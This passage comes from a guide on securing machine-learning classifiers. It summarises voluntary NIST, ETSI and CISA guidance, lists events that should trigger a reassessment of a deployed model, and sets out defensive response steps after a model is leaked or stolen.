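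The other main documents are voluntary. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework organises risk management under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Vassilev and colleagues state that NIST's practical guidance has no legal force. The European standards body ETSI sets baseline security requirements for AI in its specification TS 104 223, which becomes binding on a supplier if a customer writes it into a contract or a law adopts it.

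CISA says its guidance is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. The agency also warns that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure. A plant owner therefore can't assume that a classifier that meets a general AI standard is safe to use for controlling a pump.

### When to reopen the assessment

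An assessment describes a particular model in a particular system, and a change to either can make it wrong. The owner should decide in advance which events require a reassessment and who is responsible for noticing them.

| Event | What to do again |
|---|---|
| Someone may have copied the model | Assume white-box access and begin the response to a leak |
| Someone publishes a new attack or tool | Adapt it to the system and repeat the test |
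| The owner retrains, compresses or replaces the model | Repeat the white-box test and try attacks made on the old version |
| The organisation uses the model for a new purpose or gives it more authority | Trace each wrong output to its harm again |
| A safeguard changes, or two safeguards start to use the same supplier or data | Test the whole system and measure how often both fail together |
| Staff find a group of errors they can't explain | Examine the inputs for deliberate changes |

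A new use can be the easiest of these to overlook because nobody has changed the model. For example, a shop may use a classifier to count people at its entrance, where a missed person hardly matters. If the owner later connects it to an automatic door, a missed person could get hurt. The original estimate of harm then no longer applies, even though the test results may still be accurate.

The assessment should also expire on a fixed date, because a thief may copy a model without anyone noticing. A year is reasonable for a stable system, but a malware detector needs more frequent tests because its opponents change their methods every week.

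### The first steps after a leak

The owner needs a response plan before a leak happens. CISA recommends that incident plans cover attacks on an AI system and explain how to bypass or replace it. The following order of steps suits a model that runs on the owner's servers.

1. Reduce the model's authority. A bank can lower its payment limits and hold more payments for review, and a plant can switch to conventional controls. If people could get hurt and no safe fallback exists, stop the system.
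2. Close the route that the intruder or insider used, and preserve the access logs before anyone rebuilds the affected machines.
3. Find out what left and when. Check for thresholds, trusted-file lists and the code that prepares inputs as well as the weights. Take the earliest possible date of the theft, not the date of discovery.
4. Attack the leaked version with full knowledge. The results show what the thief can now do and which safeguards still work.
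5. Search the decisions since the earliest possible date of the theft for similar inputs. Check the most valuable ones first, while the organisation may still be able to recover money or warn someone.
6. Tell the people who need to act, including the supplier, affected customers, insurers and regulators. If the thief also took personal data, EU data-protection law generally gives the organisation 72 hours after discovery to notify the regulator.
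7. Build a replacement, and test attacks from the leaked model on it before restoring its authority.

Changing the decision threshold is quicker than retraining, but it stops only the attacks that barely succeed. The bank shouldn't raise its payment limits again if that is the only change it has made.

A company that ships its model to customers should start its response when it learns of a working attack, whether a researcher reports it privately or someone publishes it. It can't wait for a leak, because attackers may have had the model since the first sale. The company can prepare by practising an emergency update and measuring how long it takes to reach 95% of devices. If that takes three weeks, the company should plan for three weeks of attacks and decide which features it can turn off remotely during that time.
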